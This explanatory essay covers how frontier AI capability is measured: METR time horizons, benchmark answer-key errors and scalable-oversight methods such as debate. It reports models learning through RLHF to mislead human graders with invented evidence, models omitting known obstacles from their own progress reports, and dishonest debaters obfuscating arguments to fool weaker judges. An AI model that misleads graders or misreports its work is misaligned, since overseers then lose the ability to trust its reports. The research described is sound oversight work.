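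Cotra, who works at METR, raises a different problem, which is that very long tasks may be more like bundles of shorter ones. A team could divide up a software project that takes one person a year, but several people couldn't usefully split an hour of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the last. METR already refuses to count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. If most year-long work consists of pieces that take a few weeks, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might also manage much longer projects, and a horizon of 2,000 hours would not mean much more than one of 200. Cotra thinks dividing projects up this way probably won't work completely, because doing it well is itself hard. One of her colleagues has suggested instead measuring how long a large team would take.

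### Disputes over what the horizon means

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the human times are too weak to support the chart. METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its staff's professional network, and a typical task had only about three successful attempts. METR paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, although they also earned bonuses for speed. If the pay did slow them down, the horizons would be too long. But like other errors in human times, this would distort the trend only if the effect differed between short and long tasks.

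Witkin's complaint about leaked solutions is harder to answer with a recalculation. About 34% of HCAST tasks have solutions publicly available online, so models may have seen some of them in training. If so, the models would seem more able than they are, however accurately METR timed the people.

The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. They have clear instructions and a score that a program can calculate, a single mistake rarely does much damage, and nobody else changes the environment while the model works. METR had acknowledged all of this and rated its tasks for "messiness". In the original results, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline. That is a fair criticism of how people have used the chart, but the results only cover models up to early 2025, so they can't show how today's models would do.

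Responding to the chart that includes Mythos Preview, Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a model that succeeds half the time is of little use to anyone who needs reliable work, and that METR's tasks leave plenty of room for improvement if the standard is 80% or 95%. He is right about the second point, since Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of only about four hours, well within the suite's range. A stricter threshold keeps an old test useful for longer, but the test then measures consistency on tasks of moderate length. It still can't measure the hardest thing a model can do at least sometimes.

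A model with a 50% success rate mostly succeeds or fails consistently on a given task, whereas Marcus's first point assumes a coin toss on every task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. It does not publish a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. People also fail some tasks, and more often as the tasks get longer, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with people's success rate on the same tasks. METR has been reluctant to use its own data for this comparison because the people it hired had little reason to persist with long tasks.

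In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the chart with figures AI companies have released about their own work. At Google, models succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks that take a person about 9 minutes. At OpenAI, the task length for the same success rate was about 16 minutes after Naam adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Both are far below the four hours METR measured for Mythos Preview.

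Part of the difference comes from who does the tasks. METR's professionals start without background in the project, like new hires, whereas a company's own researchers know the code and may finish the same work up to ten times faster. Naam accepts this but finds a gap larger than tenfold. The rest of the gap probably reflects how much harder it is to work with unclear goals and results that no program can score.

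At a threshold of 50%, the same models look considerably stronger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Agents are therefore improving at real work, as they are on METR's chart, but at a lower level, and no single time horizon describes their performance well.

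### Is an hour always an hour?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with f(log₂ t), a curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI and can bend to fit the data. They checked how well each version predicted results on tasks not used to fit it.

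The flexible curve predicted better, and it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold on METR's chart. Outside the flat region, METR's assumption held up well.

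Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into time, the rescaled result was almost identical to METR's original chart. So the chart may be a good record of ability even where its units are misleading. There is less evidence for tasks beyond the old ceiling, and they see no reason why the same nearly straight line must continue there. The curve could become flat or steep again.

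A model's horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a set of mathematical programming problems and got a useful ranking of models. It describes the horizons as summaries of one benchmark rather than constants of a model, because they change with the choice of people and problems.

### Joining benchmarks on one scale

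The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one number for each model. It doesn't require knowing how long tasks take people, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that the number has no everyday meaning like "tasks that take a person four hours".

Item response theory can put two benchmarks on the same scale if some models have taken both. Suppose a model scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. If all items within each benchmark are treated as equally difficult, the Rasch formula puts the model's ability 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 3 units harder. If another model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, its ability is 1 unit higher than the first model's. The formula can then estimate how it would probably do on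 the easy benchmark. An index that links benchmarks this way can follow progress over many years, even though no single benchmark was useful throughout.

But a combined test has no items harder than the hardest in its component benchmarks, so adding a benchmark helps measure the best models only if it has items they still fail. The information in a combined test is still the sum of p(1 − p) over its items, and every term is tiny for a model far above the hardest items. For a model of ability 8, adding 100 items of difficulty 0 to the earlier test with 100 items of difficulty 3 reduces the standard error only from 1.23 to 1.20.

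A single scale also assumes that one kind of ability explains the results on all the benchmarks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure has equal units, as a thermometer does, so nobody can say whether a five-point gain at the top is the same improvement as a five-point gain lower down. The results also depend on the mix of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, and warned that other kinds of work may not have sped up similarly.

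Forecasters have nevertheless used such indices to extend METR's chart past its ceiling. Among the models METR had measured, each five-point increase in the ECI went with roughly one doubling of the 80% horizon. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam's own calculation also extends the relationship beyond the models it was based on, and puts the horizons implied by the ECI at 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. Both sets of numbers will be wrong if longer tasks get harder for AI at a different rate, and checking this requires tasks that the new models fail.

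## What can be measured when the answer key is wrong or missing?

A mistake in the answer key costs an accurate system marks and can earn marks for an inaccurate one. Take a benchmark of yes/no questions whose key is right 90% of the time, and a system whose mistakes are unrelated to the key's. The two agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, so a system with a true accuracy of a will get

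score = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

Systems that are 90%, 95% and 100% accurate therefore score 82%, 86% and 90%. The scores are in the right order but closer together, so testers need more questions to tell the systems apart. If the last two systems answer the same questions, testers need about 76 questions with a perfect key, and about 121 with the faulty one, before the gap between the systems' scores is twice its standard error.

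Errors in the key distort scores much more when a system shares them. If 10% of the key's answers are wrong, a system that copies all of them scores 100%, while a system that is always right scores 90%. Even a system that repeats half of the key's mistakes and makes none of its own scores 95%. A model can learn these mistakes by seeing the key during training, or from the same flawed textbook that the question's writer learned from.

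The same arithmetic gives the probability that the key is wrong when a system disagrees with it. The key is wrong in 31% of disagreements with a system that is 80% accurate, and in 92% of disagreements with one that is 99% accurate. As systems improve, test makers who count every disagreement as the system's error will therefore be wrong about a larger share of disagreements.

### Disputed answers in expert exams

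Some newer and harder exams have higher error rates than MMLU's 6.5%.

FutureHouse, which develops AI agents for scientific research, used a literature-search agent and independent specialists to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed papers contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, the exam's makers had already run a bug bounty, which ended four months before the audit came out, and had removed every correctly reported error.

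Published papers can be wrong, so some of the 30% of answers in dispute may be right. The exam's makers later ran their own check and put the figure at 18%. Either rate is high for an exam written by specialists. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

The rule that a question had to defeat the leading models probably raised the share of wrong answers in the key, as Ríos also suggests. Suppose contributors send in 1,000 questions with short, exact answers, and the key is wrong for 50 of them. The models can solve 80% of the questions. Of the 950 questions with a correct key, the filter keeps the 190 that the models fail. But it keeps nearly all of the 50 with a wrong key, because a model that solves one of those is marked wrong. The share of wrong answers in the key rises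 from 5% to about 21%. Any benchmark that selects questions by what models get wrong will collect errors in this way, and the effect is stronger with better models.

FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that it had vetted. The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions.

### Who was wrong in physics?

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, carried out the most detailed of these audits. The group, based mainly at Yale, asked faculty and graduate researchers to find out why models lost marks on six physics benchmarks, one of them the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. For four of the benchmarks, the experts looked only at questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. For the other two, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they reviewed questions whether or not the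 model had failed them. They traced each apparent error to the benchmark (a wrong key or a faulty question), to the grader or to the model:

| Benchmark | Benchmark at fault | Grader at fault | Model at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 |
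| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

The model was at fault in only 19 of 308 cases. Many of the grading errors were trivial. In one PHYBench problem, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the grading program gave it no credit because the key listed the same quantity as √6P/18. Faulty questions often left out a convention. One CritPt problem required the energy of a quantum magnet but didn't specify which of two standard definitions of the spin operators to use, which changes the energy by a factor of four.

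The audit raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam from 47.3% to 78.7%. The two scores are hard to compare because the team had removed 86 of the 202 questions. If the model had scored zero on those 86, removing them would by itself have raised its score to 82%. The experts had also looked for faults only in questions the model always failed, so faulty questions on which it happened to match the key stayed in.

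This selection may have affected the ranking. Before the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and the open model Kimi K3 all scored about 47%. Afterwards they scored 78.7%, 75.7% and 72.8%. Removing the faulty questions may have exposed a real difference, since errors in an answer key tend to hide differences between models, or it may have favoured the model whose failures guided the search. An audit that also included a random sample of the questions marked correct could distinguish between these explanations.

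The experts could not get CritPt's official answers, so they derived their own for 56 of the 70 problems. Against these answers, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the original wording, whereas Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% for the full set. Repairing the wording and dropping two problems raised the score to 87.5%. So the wording explains little of the gap, and nearly all of it must come from the answers, the grading or the 14 problems the experts did not review.

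The audited problems all have a definite final answer. Ansari and colleagues also had AI agents work on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Programming benchmarks usually replace the written answer with a set of tests that the finished program must pass. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives a model a report of a real bug and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. OpenAI built this benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500 that seemed sound.

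OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company rechecked 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests tried to import a function called get_annotation, so any otherwise correct program that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

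The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. If those tasks were impossible, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had judged almost impossible. For one task, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name. This is a case of a system scoring well by matching a faulty answer key. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, all of them could reproduce details of some tasks or their original solutions, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

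OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these by running the tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before reading the automatic analysis, and counted 249 broken tasks.

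The best score on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, in eight months. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must still have passed at least 56. Some of these passes probably came from lenient tests that accepted an incomplete fix, which the engineers considered the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. A broken benchmark can therefore overstate ability on some tasks and understate it on others, and the total score doesn't show which effect is larger.

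### When the model corrects the experts

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) began with a better answer key than most, but a model still found mistakes in it. The paper collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. Many contributors changed some parameters of a problem from one of their own recent papers, so they could get the new answer by adapting their existing code. Anyone else would have to find the paper, understand it and rebuild the calculation.

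To avoid disputes over equivalent formulas, the researchers asked for numbers. Where the answer was a formula, they supplied values for the quantities in it and for some irrelevant ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run programs, got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the three other systems solved between 21 and 34. The researchers ran each system only once, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

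Astra had at first appeared to fail several more problems. When the researchers took these back to the specialists, the specialists' solutions were found to contain subtle errors. In every case, the corrected answer matched Astra's.

Agreement of this kind is much stronger evidence than agreement on a yes/no question, where two wrong answers always match. Two people who make unrelated mistakes in a long calculation will hardly ever get the same number, so a match between an expert's number and a model's is good evidence that both are right, provided that they worked independently. That condition did not always hold here, since some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems. If a tool led a specialist into an error that Astra also made, the two answers would have matched and nobody would have rechecked them.

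The one problem Astra failed asked for a differential equation that would produce a given curve. The problem's author had started from the equation and so knew something the solver had to guess. Chandra and colleagues say the intended solution also involves some play on the terms of the question. None of the five systems found it. The problem may be hard or just loosely worded, and one item isn't enough to tell which.

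Correcting an answer key in this way requires specialists who can recognise their own mistake once a model's answer draws attention to it. For many questions nobody can do that, either because the reasoning is beyond them or because the people who judge the answers disagree.

### Using agreement to limit accuracy

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows that a tester can sometimes prove a model more accurate than people without knowing a single correct answer. The method applies to classification, where the answer is one of a few labels, and it needs several people to label the same items. It calculates an upper limit on their average accuracy and a lower limit on the model's.

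For the upper limit, suppose two annotators are each right with probability a. If their successes are independent, both are right with probability a², and two people who are both right must agree. They may also agree on a wrong label, so they agree at least a² of the time. Turning this round, a can be at most the square root of their rate of agreement. If they agree on 81% of the items, neither can be more than 90% accurate. For K annotators, where ℓᵢ is the label that annotator i gives, the limit on their average accuracy is

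U = √( (1/K²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ P(ℓᵢ = ℓⱼ) )

The sum includes each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always 1, so U is slightly too high when there are few annotators. Xu and colleagues also use a tighter approximation that leaves those terms out.

The proof assumes that annotators' successes are not negatively correlated, meaning that when one annotator gets an item right, another is at least as likely as usual to get it right. This is reasonable if some items are easier than others, because everyone tends to do well on the easy ones. It could fail if the annotators had complementary expertise, such as a botanist and a zoologist who each know only their own half of the items.

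For the lower limit, the tester combines the human labels, for instance by majority vote, and measures the rate L at which the model agrees with the result. When the combined label is right, the model agrees only if it is also right. When the combined label is wrong, the proof assumes that the model is at least as likely to give the correct label as the same wrong one. The model's accuracy is then at least L, so an ordinary benchmark score is a lower limit on accuracy as long as this assumption holds. It fails in the opening example, where the system that copied the key's mistakes scored 100% but was only 90% accurate.

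If L, the lower bound on the model's accuracy, is greater than U, the upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy, the model beats the average annotator. Suppose five people answer yes/no questions independently, each with an accuracy of 80%. Any two of them agree 68% of the time, so U is 86%. Their majority vote is right 94% of the time. A model that is 99% accurate will agree with the majority on about 93% of the questions, so L is about 93% and the tester can conclude that the model beats the average person. A model that is 90% accurate also beats these people, but the tester cannot show this with the method because L is only 85%, below U.

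Both rates come from a finite number of items, N, so the tester has to allow for luck. Xu and colleagues divide the margin between L and U into two allowances for sampling error, tᵤ and tₗ. The confidence that the model beats the average annotator is then at least

1 − exp(−2N·tᵤ²) − exp(−2N·tₗ²)

They applied this to published results on two language tasks. The first task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Five annotators had labelled each of 10,000 items, and U was 90.4%, or 87.9% by the tighter approximation. A model called SemBERT agreed with the combined labels on 91.9% of items, which gave a confidence above 99.9% using the tighter figure. The second task is to classify a sentence as positive or negative. The best model, StructBERT, scored 97.1% against a U of 96.0%, but with only 1,821 items the confidence was 62%, even using the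 tighter figure. When the sentiment task had five labels instead of two, no model passed.

A model may satisfy the second assumption less often than these results suggest. The assumption held when Xu and colleagues asked models for the most common colour or shape in 100 generated pictures, a test for which they knew the correct answers. But they had trained those models on other generated pictures, whereas the language models had learned from labels that people had written. People who label training data may make the same mistakes as people who label test data, and a model that has learned those mistakes will sometimes prefer the annotators' wrong label to the correct one. Xu and colleagues give good advice in recommending that the assumptions be checked on a small set of items with known answers, but this is impossible where nobody knows any of the answers.

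Even if the assumptions hold, the certificate shows only that a model beats the average annotator, who is often an ordinary person working for a small fee. It would show that a model beats the typical expert only if experts did the labelling. L also has a ceiling, because a perfect model agrees with the majority only when the majority is right. Once models are far more accurate than the majority vote, the method can no longer tell them apart.

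### Looking for contradictions

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed a method that requires no human answers. A tester who cannot tell whether an answer is right may still know how the answers to several questions should be related. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

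In their notation, P is a relation between questions x₁, x₂, … and Q is a relation that must then hold between the correct answers. A model f is consistent if

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

When P holds but Q does not, at least one of the answers must be wrong, although the tester can't tell which.

Chess is a good test case because programs play far better than people, yet any amateur knows some of the relations that should hold between ratings of positions. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating the board should not change the rating. The rating should also stay the same after a player makes their only legal move, or the move the program considers best. Swapping the two players' pieces and whose turn it is should not change the rating for the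 player to move.

| Check | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but could matter. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate fell to zero, because White could now force checkmate.

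Letting Leela examine eight times as many positions before answering cut the failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. The number of failures found also depended on how the tester searched. With a stronger version than the one in the table, the researchers replaced random positions with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the positions that produce the worst contradictions, and found up to nine times as many of the large failures. A failure rate therefore depends on both the system and how hard the tester searched, so comparing two systems means little unless the tester searched equally hard in both.

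The second experiment asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for 380 forecasts about events that mostly lay years ahead. Fluri and colleagues measured each contradiction on a scale from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2:

| Check | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite should add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question should not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
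| A total should not fall, or a record get worse, over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional forecasts should obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Randomness alone did not explain these failures. When the researchers asked the same question four times in the same words, they got less than a fifth as many strong contradictions as when they reworded it.

Bayes' rule requires that P(A given B) · P(B) equal P(B given A) · P(A). GPT-4 did little better on this check than the older model, and Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks may therefore keep finding errors as models improve. But the rate of strong violations is high partly because they took the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of only 0.04 counts as strong. By contrast, the probabilities of an event and its opposite have to add up to more than 20 percentage points above or below 100%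 to count as a strong violation.

A tester can learn from such a contradiction before the outcome is known. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that women will hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035, and a 55% chance that they will not. These add up to 115%, so at least one forecast is too high by 7.5 points or more. Subtracting 7.5 points from each gives 52.5% and 47.5%. Forecasters often measure error by squaring the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If women do win a majority, the original pair has a total error of 0.40² + 0.55² = 0.4625, and the corrected pair 0.475² + 0.475² = 0.4513. If they don't, the totals are 0.5625 and 0.5513. The corrected pair has the smaller error either way, so the tester can improve the forecasts without knowing anything about American politics.

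The third experiment concerned legal decisions, which people often dispute even after a court has ruled. A small language model predicted whether the facts of a case showed a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the prediction. But when the researchers reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped. Only 7% flipped in the other direction.

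The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 real suspects, and for ten variants of each with a better or worse criminal record. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a variant with a worse record. The bail decisions were more consistent than the forecasts, probably because the model was given only a few facts about each suspect and a simple rule is easy to apply consistently.

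### Consistent but wrong

Testers cannot use consistency as the only measure of ability, because a system can be consistent without being good at the task. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would pass all four chess checks. A forecaster that answered 50% to every question would pass the checks on opposites, rewording and Bayes' rule. A judge that refused bail to everyone would pass the check that committing another crime never improves a suspect's chance of bail. Testers also need evidence of skill, such as the games that Leela wins.

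A contradiction proves that something is wrong if the relation itself is sound, but that isn't always certain. GPT-4 wrote the reworded questions, and the researchers may have missed a subtle change of meaning when they checked them by hand. Even the rule that a 100-metre record never gets slower has an exception, because officials can strike out a record for doping.

If the relation is sound, contradictions set an upper limit on accuracy, complementing the lower limit from Xu and colleagues. If a system gives contradictory yes/no answers to 10% of separate pairs of questions, at least 5% of its answers are wrong, so its accuracy is at most 95%. In practice the limit is often too loose to be useful. The bail experiment covered 17,160 suspects, real and invented, and its 78 contradictions prove only that at least about 0.5% of the decisions were wrong, though the true share could be far higher.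 Contradictions also don't prove that a system is worse than people, who might contradict themselves more often on the same questions.

A tester who finds no contradictions learns only a little more. In the 400,000 positions where the researchers swapped the two sides, Leela's ratings never differed by more than 0.75. That puts the true rate of such failures below about 0.001%, but only for this check and for positions like those in the sample. A different check, or a deliberate search for failures, might find many.

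The language models in these experiments are several generations old, and the leading models of 2026 would surely do better on the same questions. But the newer models still give inconsistent answers to easier questions, such as Kelly and colleagues' simple prompts.

Developers could also train a model to pass particular checks without making it more accurate or even more consistent in general. Fluri and colleagues tried a simple version of this by telling GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. The rate of strong contradictions fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposite questions, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded questions and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. The Bayes' rule check used only 51 sets of questions, so that increase may be due to chance, but there was no sign that the improvement carried over to other checks. To keep consistency checks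 informative, testers would have to hold some back or keep inventing new ones.

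## Can people or weaker AI systems judge work they could not do?

Consistency checks can expose mistakes without an answer key, but they can't show whether a research plan, a legal brief or a business strategy is good, so someone has to judge the work. When a question has a short answer, the grader only compares that answer with the key, which is why a small model could grade Humanity's Last Exam. An open-ended task may have many good responses that look nothing alike, so the grader has to understand each one well enough to judge it.

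Programs that count the words a response shares with a reference answer don't help much, because two excellent business plans may have hardly a sentence in common. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) calls such measures ineffective for open-ended questions. Human graders can handle the variety, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. *EuroExec* (2026), in which experts graded how models handled executive decisions, points out that a different group of experts would have given different numbers. If the original experts are no longer available when a new model comes out, the organisers have to repeat the whole study to make a fair comparison.

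### Persuasive work and correct work

A grader who can't check every claim has to rely partly on signs of quality, such as clear writing, a confident tone and plausible sources. Good work usually has these signs. But if developers train a model to win graders' approval, it can learn to produce them even when its work is poor.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. In the study, people had a few minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered questions about long stories or solved programming problems. After RLHF, people approved more of the model's work, but the model was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the stories and 18 on the programming.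 Without being trained to deceive, the model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed simple tests but were hard to read. People would probably have caught more errors with more time, but no practical amount of time may be enough to judge work far beyond their own ability.

AI graders may create the same problem. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) gives the impression that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. In a safety report quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that its two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A grader who reads only the model's report will rate such work too highly.

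### Sandwiching

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker judges supervise or assess stronger systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines the problem as correctly rewarding the behaviour people want even when they can't judge it efficiently themselves. Researchers can tell whether such a method worked only if they test it on a task where someone knows the right answer.

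In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a kind of experiment, now called sandwiching, in which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts use the method being tested to get good answers from the model or to judge its work. The experts only check the results at the end. If the non-experts come close to the experts' standard, the method has made up for most of the expertise they lacked.

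Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People without specialist knowledge chatted with an unreliable language model while answering MMLU exam questions and questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed. On both tasks they scored about ten percentage points higher than the model alone, and higher than people without the model, though still below experts. They only questioned the model and judged for themselves when to believe it.

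The model made mistakes, but nobody had trained it to win people over, so the experiment barely tests the problem that Wen and colleagues found. Sandwiching also needs experts who are better than the model. The leading models now score about as well on MMLU as experts are thought to, so repeating the experiment would require harder questions or an artificial handicap for the judge, which most research on debate uses.

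### Two models and a judge

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two models take turns arguing for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. This works only if lying is harder than exposing a lie. An honest debater needs to find just one false step in its opponent's case and break it down until the judge can check it, without teaching the judge the whole subject.

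In the mathematical version of this argument, a judge who can only do quick computations can check an answer to an NP problem if someone supplies a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Some of these problems amount to working out who would win a complicated board game if both sides played perfectly. The judge could never examine every line of play, but the debaters would each choose their best moves, so the judge would have only one game to check. Real debaters aren't perfect, so the theorem doesn't show how well the method will work in practice.

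In a first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It recognised 59.4% of the digits without a debate and 88.9% with one. In the debate, two programs took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one.

In two early studies from 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people to judge the possible answers to hard reading-comprehension questions. Some judges read arguments for and against the answers, which other people had written in one round for the first study and two for the second. These judges did no better than those who had no arguments to read.

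Later studies ran longer debates and let the debaters prove what a text said. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid a story from the judge but not from two human debaters, who could show the judge verified quotations from it. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and compared debate with letting the judge answer without help.

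| Study | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Image classifier shown six pixels | 59% | 89% |
| Michael and colleagues | People who had not seen the story | 74%, with one consultant | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People who had not seen the story | 60%, with no help | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Weaker language model that had not seen the story | 48%, with no help | 76% |

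In all of these successes the judge lacked information rather than ability. Anyone who can read would have understood the missing passage, so a debater could win by quoting it. A person judging superhuman work may have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both situations in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant was assigned an answer at random. When the judge was missing a text, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone. On mathematics, programming and logic tasks, where the judge lacked only skill, results were mixed on whether debate beat answering alone. The evidence for debate is therefore weakest when the judge lacks ability, which is the situation that matters most for measuring superhuman ability.

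Debate between two AI advisers can help people judge real disputes more accurately than advice from one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Those who heard two advisers argue opposite sides were about 10% more accurate than those who heard only one. The gain was larger for people with mainstream beliefs than for sceptics.

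A dishonest debater can also make an argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw. Suppose it offers a proof in 1,000 steps, one of which is false. Its opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show the judge which step fails. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a new protocol in which an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent. The proof of this result assumes that the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in judging individual steps don't change the conclusion. Whether important arguments usually have this property has to be tested empirically.

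### As the gap grows

Stronger debaters could explain things to a judge better, but they could also mislead the judge more effectively. Michael and colleagues found that with more skilled debaters, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, which have no opponent. Khan and colleagues also found that judges chose the right answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive, and Kenton and colleagues found a smaller improvement. These results suggest that an opponent gives some protection against a persuasive liar, because a persuasive honest debater can respond.

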